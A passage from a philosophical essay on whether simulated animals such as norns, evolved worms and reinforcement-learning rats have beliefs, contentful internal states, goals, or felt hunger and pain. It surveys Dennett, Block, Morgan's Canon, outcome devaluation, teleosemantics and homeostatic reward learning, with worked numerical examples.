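Dennett could accept both descriptions. He imagines two observers who attribute different beliefs to the same person and sometimes make opposite predictions, although each does well overall. In his view there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right, and the choice may depend on how much effort and error an observer will tolerate. Greater accuracy usually takes more effort, but for the norn the description in terms of habits is probably both easier to use and more accurate, which leaves little reason to talk about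 its beliefs. There is more reason to talk about its hunger, because the third observer also has to assume a drive that rises and falls.

Attributing beliefs to a creature is more useful for predicting what it will do when it can cope with circumstances nobody listed in advance. Bedau (1998), in *Philosophical Content and Method of Artificial Life*, calls this ability suppleness. A person who wants a beer and thinks there is one in the kitchen will go and get it, unless the conversation is too interesting to leave or the house is on fire. Such exceptions are endless, and most of them make sense. Reynolds's simulated flocks show a little suppleness when they divide around a column and rejoin on the other side, but a handful of rules is enough to produce this.

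### An animal that looks everything up

Even perfectly supple behaviour might come from something with no mind. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines programmers who list every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. At each turn, their machine picks a listed conversation that begins with what has been typed so far and types its next line. It would answer any remark sensibly, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every clever reply. He compares it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other.

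Block extends his argument about conversation to a robot that behaves like a person in every situation. He therefore has to argue that the robot's senses could be limited to a finite number of distinct signals without making it less intelligent. That step is unnecessary for a simulated animal, because its senses already consist of a finite set of numbers.

Consider one that receives one of 10 possible inputs at each step and lives for 20 steps. Its response may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the table needs an entry for every possible history. There are 10 histories after one step, 100 after two and 10²⁰ after twenty. The whole table has

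10 + 10² + … + 10²⁰ = 111,111,111,111,111,111,110 entries.

At one byte each, they would fill about 111 million one-terabyte disks. A norn's table would be far larger. Even if each of the norn's 128 or so sensory inputs could only be on or off, they would allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations at a single step.

Block accepts that his machine may be physically impossible, since an hour's conversation could require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of sentences. He thinks this does not matter, because if having a mind just is behaving in a certain way, then no possible thing could behave that way without a mind, however large it had to be. One response adds that the behaviour must come from a process that avoids this explosion in size. Block replies that this is a condition on the creature's inner workings, so anyone who adds it has given up judging by behaviour alone.

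The size of the table still affects what we can infer from behaviour in practice. Dennett argues that brains must represent things in some compact and extensible way, because nothing else could produce such varied behaviour from a finite number of cells. Varied behaviour is therefore good evidence of inner organisation, even if having a mind requires more than behaving well. Less varied behaviour is weaker evidence, because a small table could produce it. A test with 10 possible inputs at each of 3 steps needs only 1,110 entries, which a programmer could write by hand.

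Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's condition about puppets would also exclude a table of responses if people had chosen each one by thinking about what the animal should do, but not if the table had been filled automatically by running a norn's program through every possible history. Block's chess player is a better comparison for that second case, because the table would repeat responses that the norn's program had already selected.

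### Cheap tricks in games

Game designers produce an appearance of intelligence by much simpler means than Block's hypothetical table. In *Trigens Can't Swim*, Pinchbeck (2008) describes how shooting games encourage players to take the intentional stance. In *Doom* (1993), monsters called Imps throw a fireball at any zombie that accidentally shoots them. Players see this as rage, and they learn to manoeuvre the monsters into fighting each other. Pinchbeck also gives a rule of a few lines that makes a wounded character move faster and shoot more often but less accurately. A player could easily take this for panic.

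In *Far Cry* (2004), mutant apes called Trigens drown in shallow water and normally stay out of it, so we naturally interpret them as afraid of water. Fear doesn't explain why they stay out of the water if their staying out is the only evidence of the fear. Allen makes the same point about a man who picks up his umbrella. Saying that he expects rain explains why he picks it up only if there is other evidence that he expects rain, such as a warning to his friends.

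A few shots will lure a whole group of the game's human soldiers into the water, where they cannot use their weapons. They tread water and shout abuse while the player shoots them one by one. A player who watches two soldiers through binoculars may hear one say that he hates bugs. The remark makes him seem to have a life of his own, but it is a recording triggered by the binoculars, and he never does anything else that involves bugs.

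Dennett can reply that these tricks only make players willing to take the intentional stance, whereas his criterion requires the stance to keep predicting behaviour correctly. A player who thinks the soldiers want to survive will wrongly expect them to get out of the water. People see motives even in moving geometric shapes, so a player's impression is weak evidence.

Players can also miss a real pattern. In *Halo* (2001), small aliens called Grunts ran away whenever their leader died, and at first nobody noticed. The designers added screams, arm-waving and a line announcing that the leader was dead, but one designer still estimated that less than a third of players made the connection.

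### Morgan's Canon

Psychologists who study animals have long worried about reading too much into behaviour. In 1894 C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's Canon, against explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it. Morgan's dog Tony could let itself out of the garden by lifting the gate's latch with its head, as if it understood latches. But Morgan had watched it learn to do this by putting its head through the railings in one place after another until it happened to lift the latch.

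An explanation that uses only lower faculties is not always simpler, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* lists Morgan's canon among principles of simplicity. Allen describes experiments in which low-ranking male vervet monkeys treated an infant less aggressively when they could see its mother watching through glass than when she was behind a metal sheet or a one-way mirror. After a few experiences with the mirror, the males spent more time inspecting it than interacting with the infant. One could explain their behavior by a separate habit for each kind of barrier, or by a single belief about whether the mother was watching. The habits are lower on Morgan's scale, but the belief may be the simpler explanation. Allen presents the mirror inspection as an anecdote, so it does not settle which explanation is right.

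Critics such as Elliott Sober and the primatologist Frans de Waal object that, under Morgan's canon, wrongly crediting an animal with a mind counts as a worse error than wrongly denying it one. They also argue that when closely related species behave alike, shared ancestry can make a shared psychology the simpler hypothesis. This second argument doesn't apply to norns, which share no ancestors with people.

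The best defence of the canon is that mental explanations are too hard to refute. Allen quotes the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg's example of someone who lights a cigarette because he believes that the theory of relativity is false. The action makes sense if he also believes that somebody has asked him about relativity and that lighting up signals dissent. With enough extra beliefs, any action can look rational. This is a good reason to demand independent evidence for a belief, but not to presume that the lower explanation is true. Morgan himself later allowed higher explanations where such evidence exists.

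### Changing what the food is worth

Independent evidence for a belief or a desire is hard to get because the two produce behaviour together. Bennett (1991) observes in *How to read minds in behavior* that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and shows what it thinks only if we know what it wants. A norn that walks past food may not want it or may not have recognised it. An experimenter can separate these possibilities by changing either what the norn wants or what it recognises, and keeping the other fixed.

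Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson built a criterion on this idea in 1990. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) restates the criterion that an animal's action deserves an intentional explanation only if experiments show that it depends on both a belief about what the action causes and a desire for that outcome. Donald Davidson's account of human action uses the same two elements. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) explains that, on Davidson's account, a person acts with an intention if a favourable attitude to some result and a belief about how to get it cause the action in the right way.

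The experiment that tests for desire is called outcome devaluation. Imagine two simulated rats that have learned to press a lever for food pellets. Pressing has produced a pellet 80% of the time, and each pellet is worth 10 points to them. Their only alternative is grooming, which is worth 2. The "habit rat" stores a single value for pressing, while the "planning rat" stores what pressing delivers and looks up the current value of a pellet each time it chooses.

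The experimenter now moves both rats to a cage without a lever, lets them eat pellets and then makes them ill. Pellets become worth 0 to both rats, so they refuse them. The habit rat uses this new value when deciding whether to eat but not when deciding whether to press. The experimenter then returns the rats to the lever, which no longer delivers pellets, so that neither rat can learn from new ones.

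| | Habit rat | Planning rat |
|---|---|---|
| Stored during training | Pressing is worth 8 | Pressing gives a pellet 80% of the time |
| Value of pressing before the illness | 8 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Value of pressing after the illness | 8 | 0.8 × 0 = 0 |
| First choice in the test | Press | Groom |

The habit rat works for food that it would refuse to eat. If each unrewarded press reduces the value it has stored for pressing by a quarter, that value falls from 8 to 6, 4.5, 3.4, 2.5 and 1.9. The rat presses five times before it switches to grooming. After that the two rats behave alike, so an experimenter can distinguish them only by their first presses. Since illness might simply make a rat sluggish, a careful experimenter would add a second lever that delivers sugar water, which the planning rat would keep pressing.

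If Dickinson and Balleine are right that norns are habit machines, a norn should behave like the habit rat. Suppose it learns to push a button that delivers cheese, then later eats cheese away from the button and gets sick. The connection from "hungry, button, near" to "push" has carried no signal recently, so the punishment does not weaken it.

Experimenters test for belief by changing an action's effect. Under an omission schedule, an animal gets food only if it does not approach it. Some animals keep approaching anyway, which suggests that they are not guided by a belief about what approaching does.

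Heyes and Dickinson report and answer several criticisms of the criterion by Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff. One is that no experiment can test a belief in isolation, because a researcher can always keep the hypothesis by changing another assumption. Heyes and Dickinson agree that no single result is decisive, and give an example. Making hungry rats thirsty changes how they work for sugar solution or pellets only if they have previously consumed both while thirsty. The planning rat could fail in a similar way if it learned the value of pellets while hungry and kept using that value when full until it next tasted one.

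Allen and Bekoff also questioned the omission test because chicks in one such experiment still reached the food about 30% of the time, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson replied with data from a pigeon whose pecks at a visual signal cancelled its food. The bird gradually stopped pecking, food began to follow the signal again, and the bird went back to pecking. It completed this cycle twice in 40 trials. A belief that pecking produced food should not have grown stronger just after the bird had obtained food by not pecking.

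The most important disagreement is about states that guide behaviour without this kind of practical reasoning. Allen and Bekoff suggested that a bee's mental map or a predator's image of its prey might have content even if the resulting behaviour fails the test. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could then tell such states from ones without content, given that evolution makes many automatic reactions look sensible. For a simulated bee, a programmer can partly answer this by checking whether it stores the positions of flowers and calculates its route from them. Allen and Bekoff's position is therefore easier to defend for a program whose code can be read than for a living bee, although somebody still has to explain why the stored positions count as being about flowers.

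In a living rat, an immediate drop in pressing after devaluation is evidence of a hidden structure. The structure of the two simulated rats is already visible in their code, so the result only confirms that the programs work. The test is also easy to pass. The planning rat differs from the habit rat by one stored link and one multiplication, which a programmer could add solely to pass the test. A look-up table could also pass if its entry were "groom" for every history in which pellets had caused illness.

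In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley argues that animals can have reasons for acting that apply only in a specific context, even if they lack full conceptual abilities. She requires that the animal can make mistakes and that its reasons form a coherent set. The planning rat can be mistaken, since its stored link between the lever and pellets still predicts pellets after the experimenter has disconnected the lever. With two levers and two foods, it can also combine what it has stored in ways it has never practised. This gives it a better claim than the habit rat to something like a belief and a desire, but only about levers and food.

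Devaluation tests are more informative when nobody wrote the relevant structure by hand. Researchers can read every connection strength in the network that controls a trained virtual rat and still not know whether the rat represents the outcomes of its actions. To find out, they would have to devalue an outcome and watch the rat's first responses, as they would with a living rat.

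## What could make its internal states be about anything?

Numbers stored in a program are not about flowers merely because they match the flowers' positions. To see what more might be needed, suppose an experimenter evolves small swimming creatures in a simulated pond. Food pellets give off a scent, which the program computes as a number that falls with distance. Eating a pellet adds 30 to a creature's energy, and a creature dies when its energy reaches zero. After many generations, the creatures' networks contain a unit, F, that fires when the scent exceeds 50 and makes them swim towards its source.

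The experimenter then adds decoys, which give off a slightly weaker scent than pellets and contain no energy. In a test, F fires at 95 of 100 pellets and 60 of 100 decoys. If F means "food here", 60 of its firings were false alarms and it missed 5 pellets. If it means "food or decoy here", there were no false alarms, but it missed 45 objects. If it means "scent above 50", it may have made no mistakes. A theory of content should explain which of these descriptions is right.

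### What makes the unit fire

The simplest theory is that F is about whatever activates it. Smoke means fire in roughly this way, but unlike a belief, it cannot be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the best-known version of this difficulty, the disjunction problem, to Jerry Fodor. A fox in poor light can make someone think "dog". On this theory, the thought is about dogs-or-foxes, so the person has made no mistake. By the same reasoning, F is about pellets-or-decoys.

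Dennis Stampe suggested counting only the causes that operate under normal conditions, which in the pond might be the conditions before the decoys arrived. This excludes the decoys but not the steps between a pellet and F. Under normal conditions, the program computes a scent and sends it to a sensor, which passes a signal to F, so the theory gives no reason to say that F is about the pellet rather than the scent.

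Fodor's own solution relies on an asymmetry. A cow can make someone think "horse" only because horses do, but horses would still have this effect if cows never did. A programmer could look for the same asymmetry in the pond by breaking one link at a time. If either pellets or decoys lose their scent, the other still makes F fire, but if F stops responding to scent, neither does. The effects of pellets and decoys both depend on F's response to scent, so Fodor's rule seems to make F about scent, in which case firing at a decoy is not an error.

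### What the unit is for

Teleosemantics starts from a state's function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that this helps account for error, because a thing can have a function it fails to perform. A pineal gland, for example, has the function of secreting melatonin even if it malfunctions and secretes none. Karen Neander (1991) defines a part's function as whatever such parts did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and so caused natural selection to favour the genes for the part. F led earlier creatures to food, and those creatures lived to reproduce, so F has the function of leading creatures to food, and a decoy can cause it to fail.

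Teleosemanticists disagree about what such a state represents. Their standard example is the frog, which snaps at flies but will also swallow a lead pellet tossed past it. Ruth Millikan asks what had to be true for the systems that use the signal to succeed. Snapping helped ancestral frogs only when it brought in food, so the signal means something like "food there", and the frog is wrong about the lead. Neander looks at what the visual system evolved to respond to, and concludes that the signal means "something small, dark and moving", which is true of the lead. On Millikan's approach, then, F's 60 decoy firings are errors, while Neander's suggests that F has correctly registered a strong scent.

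PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* gives this kind of indeterminacy as the main objection to such theories. Our knowledge of how frogs evolved is incomplete, but the experimenter can know the pond's history completely and the indeterminacy remains. F does not appear if evolution is rerun without the scent, because there is nothing for it to detect. It also fails to spread if the scent is kept but the pellets contain no energy, because it then gives no advantage. Selection favoured F because it responded to scent and because the scent led to food. Dennett concludes that when the evidence supports more than one account of a function, there is no further fact about which is right.

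Fred Dretske tied content to learning within an individual's life. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) illustrates his conditions with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A state of the bird's visual system correlates with red pellets, and partly because of this correlation, the bird learns to peck when the state occurs. The state then represents red pellets. F does not qualify, because the creatures inherit it. A norn's concept cell for "hungry, food, near" might qualify, because meals strengthen its connection to "push" and would not do so reliably if the cell fired at random.

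Dennett objected that evolution can produce the same arrangement as learning, so it is unclear why only learning should count. Fodor pointed out that Dretske's account needs a moment when learning ends, because a state can be wrong only once its meaning has settled. Norns never stop learning, so any such moment in a norn's life would be arbitrary.

### Worms that need a memory

Another approach is to look for a match between the structure of a creature's states and that of its surroundings. In a thermometer, for example, each height of the mercury corresponds to one temperature, and greater heights correspond to higher temperatures. A one-to-one match that preserves order or other relations is called an isomorphism. In *Evolving artificial minds and brains*, Mandik, Collins and Vereschagin used simulated worms to argue that representation requires isomorphism.

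Mandik and colleagues based their model on *C. elegans*, a tiny worm that finds food by moving towards higher concentrations of a chemical. The sensors in its head are too close together to detect a difference between the two sides, so in effect it has a single sensor. The worm can't tell from one reading which way to go. Suppose the sensor reads 40. If it read 35 a moment ago, the worm should keep going, but if it read 45, the worm should turn. They compare this to walking through fog so thick that a person can find the way out only by remembering how dense it was a few steps back.

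They built their worms in Framsticks, a program that simulates bodies, physics and evolution. One part of each worm's network drove its muscles in a steady rhythm. Another part steered, using one sensor, three intermediate neurons and one output neuron. The researchers designed the bodies and the wiring plan by hand, and let mutation change only the strengths of the connections. Selection favoured the worms that travelled furthest in their lifetimes. A worm could travel further by swimming fast and by finding food, which let it live longer.

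The experiment compared three kinds of steering network. The recurrent kind had a sensor, and every neuron connected to every other in both directions, so signals could circulate. The feed-forward kind also had a sensor but passed signals in one direction only. The "blind" kind was recurrent but had no sensory input. Four populations of each ran for 240 million steps of the program. The recurrent worms with a sensor evolved to swim towards food and stay there, much as real worms do. The feed-forward worms did no better than the blind ones, which found food only by bumping into it.

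Mandik and colleagues identified three kinds of representation in the successful worms. The sensor's activity represents the present concentration, the circulating signals represent the past concentration, and the output neuron's activity represents a muscle contraction. The evidence for the memory is indirect, since it comes from comparing how far the worms travelled. Removing the feedback connections takes away a possible memory, but it also makes the network simpler and less capable in general. Recordings showing that the circulating signals tracked past concentrations would be stronger evidence.

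They also argue that a state of this kind can represent something only if it carries information about that thing, meaning that the two are causally correlated. They think evolution could hardly produce such a correlation without an isomorphism. For example, if one level of neural activity goes with a concentration of 40, a slightly higher level will go with a slightly higher concentration.

However, isomorphisms are easy to find, so how a creature uses the match must also matter. Allen notes that a thermostat's metal coil and its plastic housing both change with the temperature, but only the coil switches the heating on.

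On this account, firing near a decoy is not an error either, because the worm's sensor represents the concentration of a chemical, and that concentration really is high near a decoy. The account does better with a faulty sensor that reads 40 when the concentration is 10. But calling that reading wrong assumes that the sensor is supposed to match the concentration, which seems to rely on the sensor's function again.

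### An agent without a circle detector

Some researchers doubt that representations are needed to explain behaviour like this. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) analyses an agent that slides left and right while circles and diamonds fall towards it. Seven distance sensors, which fan out over 30 degrees, connect through five neurons to two motor neurons. Beer evolved the network's connection strengths and some of its other properties, rewarding agents for ending up directly under circles and far from diamonds. The best agent scored an average of 97% over 10,000 random trials.

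This agent first centres itself under an object and then moves back and forth beneath it. If the object is a circle, the movements shrink until the agent stops. If it is a diamond, the agent eventually moves away. The object's width matters most. The circles are 30 units wide and the diamonds about 42, and the agent treats anything wider than about 33 as a diamond. Beer found no neuron that detected circles or corners, and no pattern of activity that stood for width. The same neurons were active with both shapes. When Beer held an object still at close range, the agent reversed its evolved behaviour, centring itself under diamonds and avoiding circles. Its ability to tell the shapes apart therefore depends on how they fall as well as on its network.

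Beer explains the agent's success by tracing how its position, the object's position and the activity of its neurons change together. He used this analysis to predict, correctly, that briefly cutting one connection during the agent's last sideways movement would make it avoid circles. When an intact agent wrongly avoids a circle, Beer treats the error as a failure of coordination, like dropping a ball while juggling, and sees no need to say that the agent mistook the circle for a diamond.

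A defender of representations can object that the agent always has the object in view, whereas the worm has to use something that is no longer there. Beer grants some of this, but replies that any system with internal states can respond differently because of its past, and nearly every physical system has internal states. The worm's circulating signals might be no more than internal states of this kind. The best reason to call them a memory is that this explains why the feed-forward worms failed. Those worms lacked the information about the past that the task required.

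The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. By Mandik and colleagues' standard, Beer's agent also has representations, because its sensors respond more strongly to closer objects. Beer denies only that anything further inside the agent represents circles. Similarly, the representations that Mandik and colleagues describe in the worms are of concentrations and muscle contractions, not of food.

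### Whose purposes?

Avoiding a circle counts as a mistake because Beer's scoring rule rewarded agents for catching circles. A critic could therefore say that the agent has no purposes of its own, only Beer's. This matters for teleosemantics because a selection process that depended on someone's intentions could not explain where intentionality comes from, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

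But Beer chose only the goal. The back-and-forth scanning spread because agents that scanned got better scores. People who breed dogs for speed decide which dogs have puppies, but they don't design the dogs' lungs, and the lungs still have a function. Some simulations have no score. In Tierra, programs that were better at copying themselves left more copies, so we have about as much reason to attribute a function to whatever helped them do so as to a part of a living organism.

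*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) takes the opposite view of AI systems, arguing that their functions come from what people design, deploy or use them for, and that a component's function is whatever it does to help the system serve that purpose. The people involved need not understand the component. For example, Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because of minerals that form tiny plates, and forming those plates was the minerals' function even though no Roman knew about them.

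This view has some strange results for simulated animals. People bought norns for entertainment. If players enjoy watching norns blunder into walls, then whatever makes them blunder is performing its function, and a norn that sees the wall clearly is malfunctioning. Functions of this kind may help engineers judge whether a system is serving its users, but they can give a norn only derived intentionality.

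Training may create functions in the same way natural selection does. Nicholas Shea argues that natural selection and learning from feedback can both make a feature persist because of its effects, and that the feature's function is then to produce those effects. Butlin extends this to artificial neural networks, because training preserves connection strengths that have the right effects and changes the others.

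Butlin also argues that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, can give the whole system goals. Suppose a simulated rat has to open a door to reach food. Opening the door brings no reward, and the rat's current estimate of its value is 0. Eating the food behind it has an estimated value of 10, which the program multiplies by 0.9 because it comes later. A common learning rule computes the error in the estimate for the door as

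reward + 0.9 × value of the next action − current value = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9.

The rule therefore raises the value of opening the door, and the rat comes to open it because of what happens next. A second network could learn to copy the rat's choices from a list of correct answers. It would behave the same way, but Butlin denies that it would have goals, because its training did not depend on the results of its actions.

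The virtual rat of 2024 learned by trial and error to move as real rats had moved, so it may have a goal in Butlin's sense. If it rears up as though to sniff for food, its training gives us reason to say that it aims to match a recording, but not that it is looking for food.

### A copy with no past

Millikan accepts that a duplicate of a person formed by accident would have no beliefs. In the best-known version, lightning strikes a Florida swamp and assembles a copy of Donald Davidson, called Swampman. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which this problem was the main reason the author's naturalist colleagues did not accept teleosemantics.

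A software Swampman would have to match another simulated animal by chance. A copied saved game does not qualify, because it gets its structure from the original and so arguably inherits the original's history as well. The worms' steering network has 20 connections, counting both directions between each pair of its five neurons. If each connection could have 100 different strengths, there would be 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ possible networks, and a chance match would practically never happen. But a cart like Braitenberg's, with two sensors and two motors, has only four possible connections. With 10 possible strengths for each, there are 10,000 possible carts, and a random generator would produce any given one about once in 10,000 attempts.

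Evolutionary experiments often start from random networks, and one of these could easily produce a cart that already steers perfectly towards a lamp. On a strict historical theory, that cart's states are about nothing, while those of an identical descendant a hundred generations later could be about the lamp. This makes the objection harder to dismiss as a fantasy about a creature formed by a chance lightning strike.

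Butlin accepts the corresponding result for agency: Swampman would not immediately be an agent. On Shea's account, Swampman would soon begin to acquire functions if it could learn, but for a cart with fixed wiring, functions would arise only once it had descendants. Accounts that ground purposes in self-maintenance don't require ancestors, and on an account like Mandik and colleagues', the first cart can have states with content as soon as its sensors respond to the lamp. Allen suggests that the answer may depend on what one wants to explain. Someone who wants to know why a creature has a certain state has to consider its history, but someone who only wants to predict its behaviour can ignore it. For example, whether Allen came into existence two seconds ago makes no difference to whether he will end his sentence with a full stop.

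### Is human intentionality any different?

Dennett rejects the contrast between original and derived intentionality. Someone could use that contrast to argue that simulated animals' intentionality is only derived, unlike people's, even if evolution and training do give them functions. Dennett's simplest example is an American drinks machine that goes into a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. Its owners move it to Panama, where for some years the quarter-balboa coin had the same size, weight and metal as the quarter. Once they use it to detect balboas, the state means "quarter-balboa" and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

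Dennett then imagines someone who wants to live until 2401 and builds a robot to protect the capsule in which they will hibernate. The robot has to find energy, anticipate dangers and form alliances, and it may develop projects that its builder would have hated. Dennett argues that if the robot's states have only derived intentionality because it exists to serve the sleeper, then our states have only derived intentionality too. Our bodies evolved as machines for preserving genes, as Richard Dawkins put it, and we have also developed projects of our own.

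An obvious reply is that human intentionality cannot derive from genes, because genes have none. Dennett agrees that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing. If so, human intentionality is not derived from anything, and most teleosemanticists would call it original. This reply leaves intact Dennett's claim that the meaning of human thoughts is only as definite as their functions can make it. F's content could be original in the same modest sense, unless the experimenter's choice of what to reward disqualifies it.

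Fodor and Searle resisted that claim about human thoughts. Dennett describes a planet where animals called schmorses look just like horses. His opponents insist that if someone from Earth is taken there and sees one, there is a fact about whether that person believes it is a horse or a schmorse. Dennett thinks there may be no such fact, just as there may be no fact about what the drinks machine's internal state represents before anyone in Panama has decided to use it.

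*Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem* (Anderson, 2012) uses a similar case to argue that intentionality depends on moral status. A robot without consciousness mines a medicinal chemical on one planet. Its owner moves it to another planet, where its detectors happen to respond to an industrial solvent instead, and installs a cheap device that corrects the names in its speech. Anderson argues that standard theories cannot determine which chemical the robot now wants, or whether the device is part of the robot. But if a kidnapper moved a neighbour who believed she was growing flowers and installed such a device in her, we would not say that the kidnapper had repaired her beliefs.

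Anderson concludes that only something that matters morally, for example because it can suffer, can have genuine beliefs. On that view, a simulated animal that felt nothing would have no genuine beliefs. But the kidnapping would be just as wrong if the content of the neighbour's thoughts were somewhat indeterminate, so we cannot infer from our outrage what determines that content.

### Simulated food, memory or real food?

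Even if F is about food, it can hardly be about real food, because no real food ever affected F or its ancestors. Only the programmer's label connects the pellets with anything edible, and that label, like the one on the norn's hunger chemical, makes no difference to what the creatures do.

The pellet is a better candidate for what F is about than the memory address where the program stores it. A pellet's record can move to a different address without affecting F, and the creature cannot tell one address from another. Mandik and colleagues hold that we should not attribute different contents to a creature that cannot tell the difference. If Chalmers is right that virtual objects are real data structures, the pellet is also a real thing in the computer, and F can be about it.

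Mandik and colleagues also need something like this view, because they suggest that supposed representations of things that do not exist, such as golden mountains, have no content. If the chemical in their simulation does not exist either, the simulated worms' sensors represent nothing. The simulation could still be a model of real worms, which respond to real chemicals, but it would no longer be an example of representation.

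### Comparing before defining

Allen thinks researchers should investigate intentionality before they try to settle on a definition of it. People studied gold long before they knew about atomic structure. They sorted samples by properties such as colour, density and hardness, and comparing the samples eventually led to a better account of what gold is. Allen proposes treating philosophers' theories of intentionality as similar rough ways of sorting, and refining them by comparing people, other animals and machines. One could start by sorting states by whether they control behaviour, or by whether similar states helped a creature's ancestors to survive.

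Allen also suggests asking whether a system can tell when its own states are misleading. A thermostat cannot distinguish a cold room from someone pulling on its coil, but people can check what they see by touching it. The decoys could test simulated animals for this ability. Suppose a creature learns from rewards, and it expects a reward of 10 from a decoy but gets 0. It may lose some interest in everything with that scent, including real pellets. A creature that recognised its mistake would still want pellets but would stop relying on the scent alone, and might touch things before eating them. Researchers could run much the same test on a living animal.

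One weakness of the comparison with gold is that people agreed that many of their samples were gold, whereas philosophers disagree about whether an acacia or a simulated worm has any intentionality. Allen can reply that the first sorting is provisional. He accepts that intentionality may turn out not to be a useful scientific concept, or that different sciences may need different versions of it. Simulated animals make this last possibility easy to take seriously. The recurrent worms have a history of selection and states that guide their behaviour, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they can detect their own mistakes. A programmer could instead write a creature that checks one sense against another but has no history of selection.

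## Could its hunger, fear or pain be felt?

Even if a simulated animal's hunger is about food, the animal may not feel it. Programmers have named many variables "hunger", "fear" or "pain", but these names are no evidence of feeling. Looking at what the variables do is more useful.

### Numbers with emotional names

*Emotional Responses in Artificial Agent-Based Systems* (Gonçalves, 2014) describes a simulated world in which two kinds of creature feed on plants and on each other. The simpler kind eats whatever plant it is standing on. The other kind also has variables named "desire to feed", "desire to replicate" and "fear". Its desire to feed is the empty fraction of its energy store, so a creature with 5 units of energy and room for 20 has a desire of 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. The creature turns paler as this number rises. Each step uses one unit of energy, and a creature with only one unit left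 stays where it is. If it meets possible prey stronger than itself, its fear outweighs its desire to feed and it does not attack.

Gonçalves modelled these variables on basic human emotions, but the creatures' "fear" is just a comparison of two strengths, and Gonçalves did not claim that they had anything like human consciousness.

One event can affect several of a norn's drives at once. Grand and colleagues give the example of a shower that makes a norn less hot, less cold and less tired, but sleepier.

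Borotschnig (2025), in *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*, sets out eight requirements for "emotion-like control", partly to exclude variables that someone has merely called "fear". The system must turn its needs into drives and an overall emotional state. It must also store past episodes with the emotions that accompanied them, and let similar episodes influence its present state. The combined state selects a general policy, such as "flee", which the system turns into a particular action. Finally, it must evaluate the result and store the new episode. Norns do not meet this standard, because experience changes their connections without leaving a record of separate episodes. Borotschnig does not claim that a system meeting all eight requirements would feel anything.

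### Where rewards come from

The main candidates for affect in simulated animals come from reward learning. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, gives the general form of the error from which Butlin's rat learned to open a door:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward, V(s) and V(s′) are the predicted values of the old and new situations, and γ is the discount factor, which was 0.9 for the rat. Neuroscientists have found that bursts of dopamine in the midbrain closely match δ.

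In many programs the designer simply chooses the rewards. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead derive them from the state of the body. Each regulated variable, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a set point. The drive D measures how far the body is from its set points, and the reward is the amount by which D falls:

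D = (Σ|set point − current level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

r = D before − D after

The sum covers all the regulated variables, and n and m determine how steeply the drive rises. Suppose a creature regulates only its energy, with a set point of 100, and that n = 4 and m = 2. The drive is then the square of the distance from 100. A pellet that adds 10 units of energy has these effects:

| Energy before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
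|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,600 | 900 | 700 |
| 80 | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| 95 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

The same pellet gives a larger reward to a hungrier creature and a punishment to one that is already full. If a creature with 60 units of energy expects nothing and then finds the pellet, δ is 700 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 700. Once it has learned to expect a reward of 700, δ is 0, although the pellet reduces its hunger as much as before. Tomasik therefore distinguishes liking from learning and associates pleasure with the reward, r. In trained animals, dopamine rises at a signal that food is coming, but people get most of their pleasure from eating the food.

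Drive can also be high while reward is zero. A creature that stays at 60 has a drive of 1,600, but its reward is 0 at every step, the same as for a creature that stays at 100. If reward were the only feeling, constant hunger would feel the same as contentment. Drive is therefore a better candidate for hunger, and reward for relief.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that, if future rewards are discounted, the behaviour that earns the most reward is also the behaviour that best keeps the body near its set points. Without discounting, a detour can earn as much as the direct route. If drive is the distance from the set point and reward is the reduction in drive, a creature 40 units away can go straight there, for rewards of 40 and then 0, or drift out to 90 first, for rewards of −50 and then 90. Both routes add up to 40. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route is still worth 40, but the detour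 is worth only −50 + 0.9 × 90 = 31.

A creature that learns in this way can also act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received a signal each day before an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the animals learned to counteract the drop, and when the signal came without ethanol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent learned the same response.

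### A negative number need not be a bad state

A negative reward does not necessarily mean that a simulated animal feels bad. Suppose a simulated rat lives for ever and can either dig, for a reward of 8 at each step, or groom, for a reward of 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, a constant reward of 1 per step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so digging for ever is worth 80 and grooming is worth 20.

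The programmer now subtracts 5 from every reward. Digging earns 3 and grooming earns −3, so their values are 30 and −30. Both values have fallen by 50, so digging is still better by 60. If the programmer subtracts another 5, the rewards become −2 and −8 and the values −20 and −80. Every reward the rat can get is now negative, but digging is still its best behaviour.

The learning signal need not change either. If the programmer subtracts 5 from every reward and also lowers the rat's stored estimates by 50, the new error is

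(r − 5) + 0.9 × (V(s′) − 50) − (V(s) − 50) = δ − 5 − 45 + 50 = δ.

If the old estimates stay in place, the rat may behave differently until it has corrected them.

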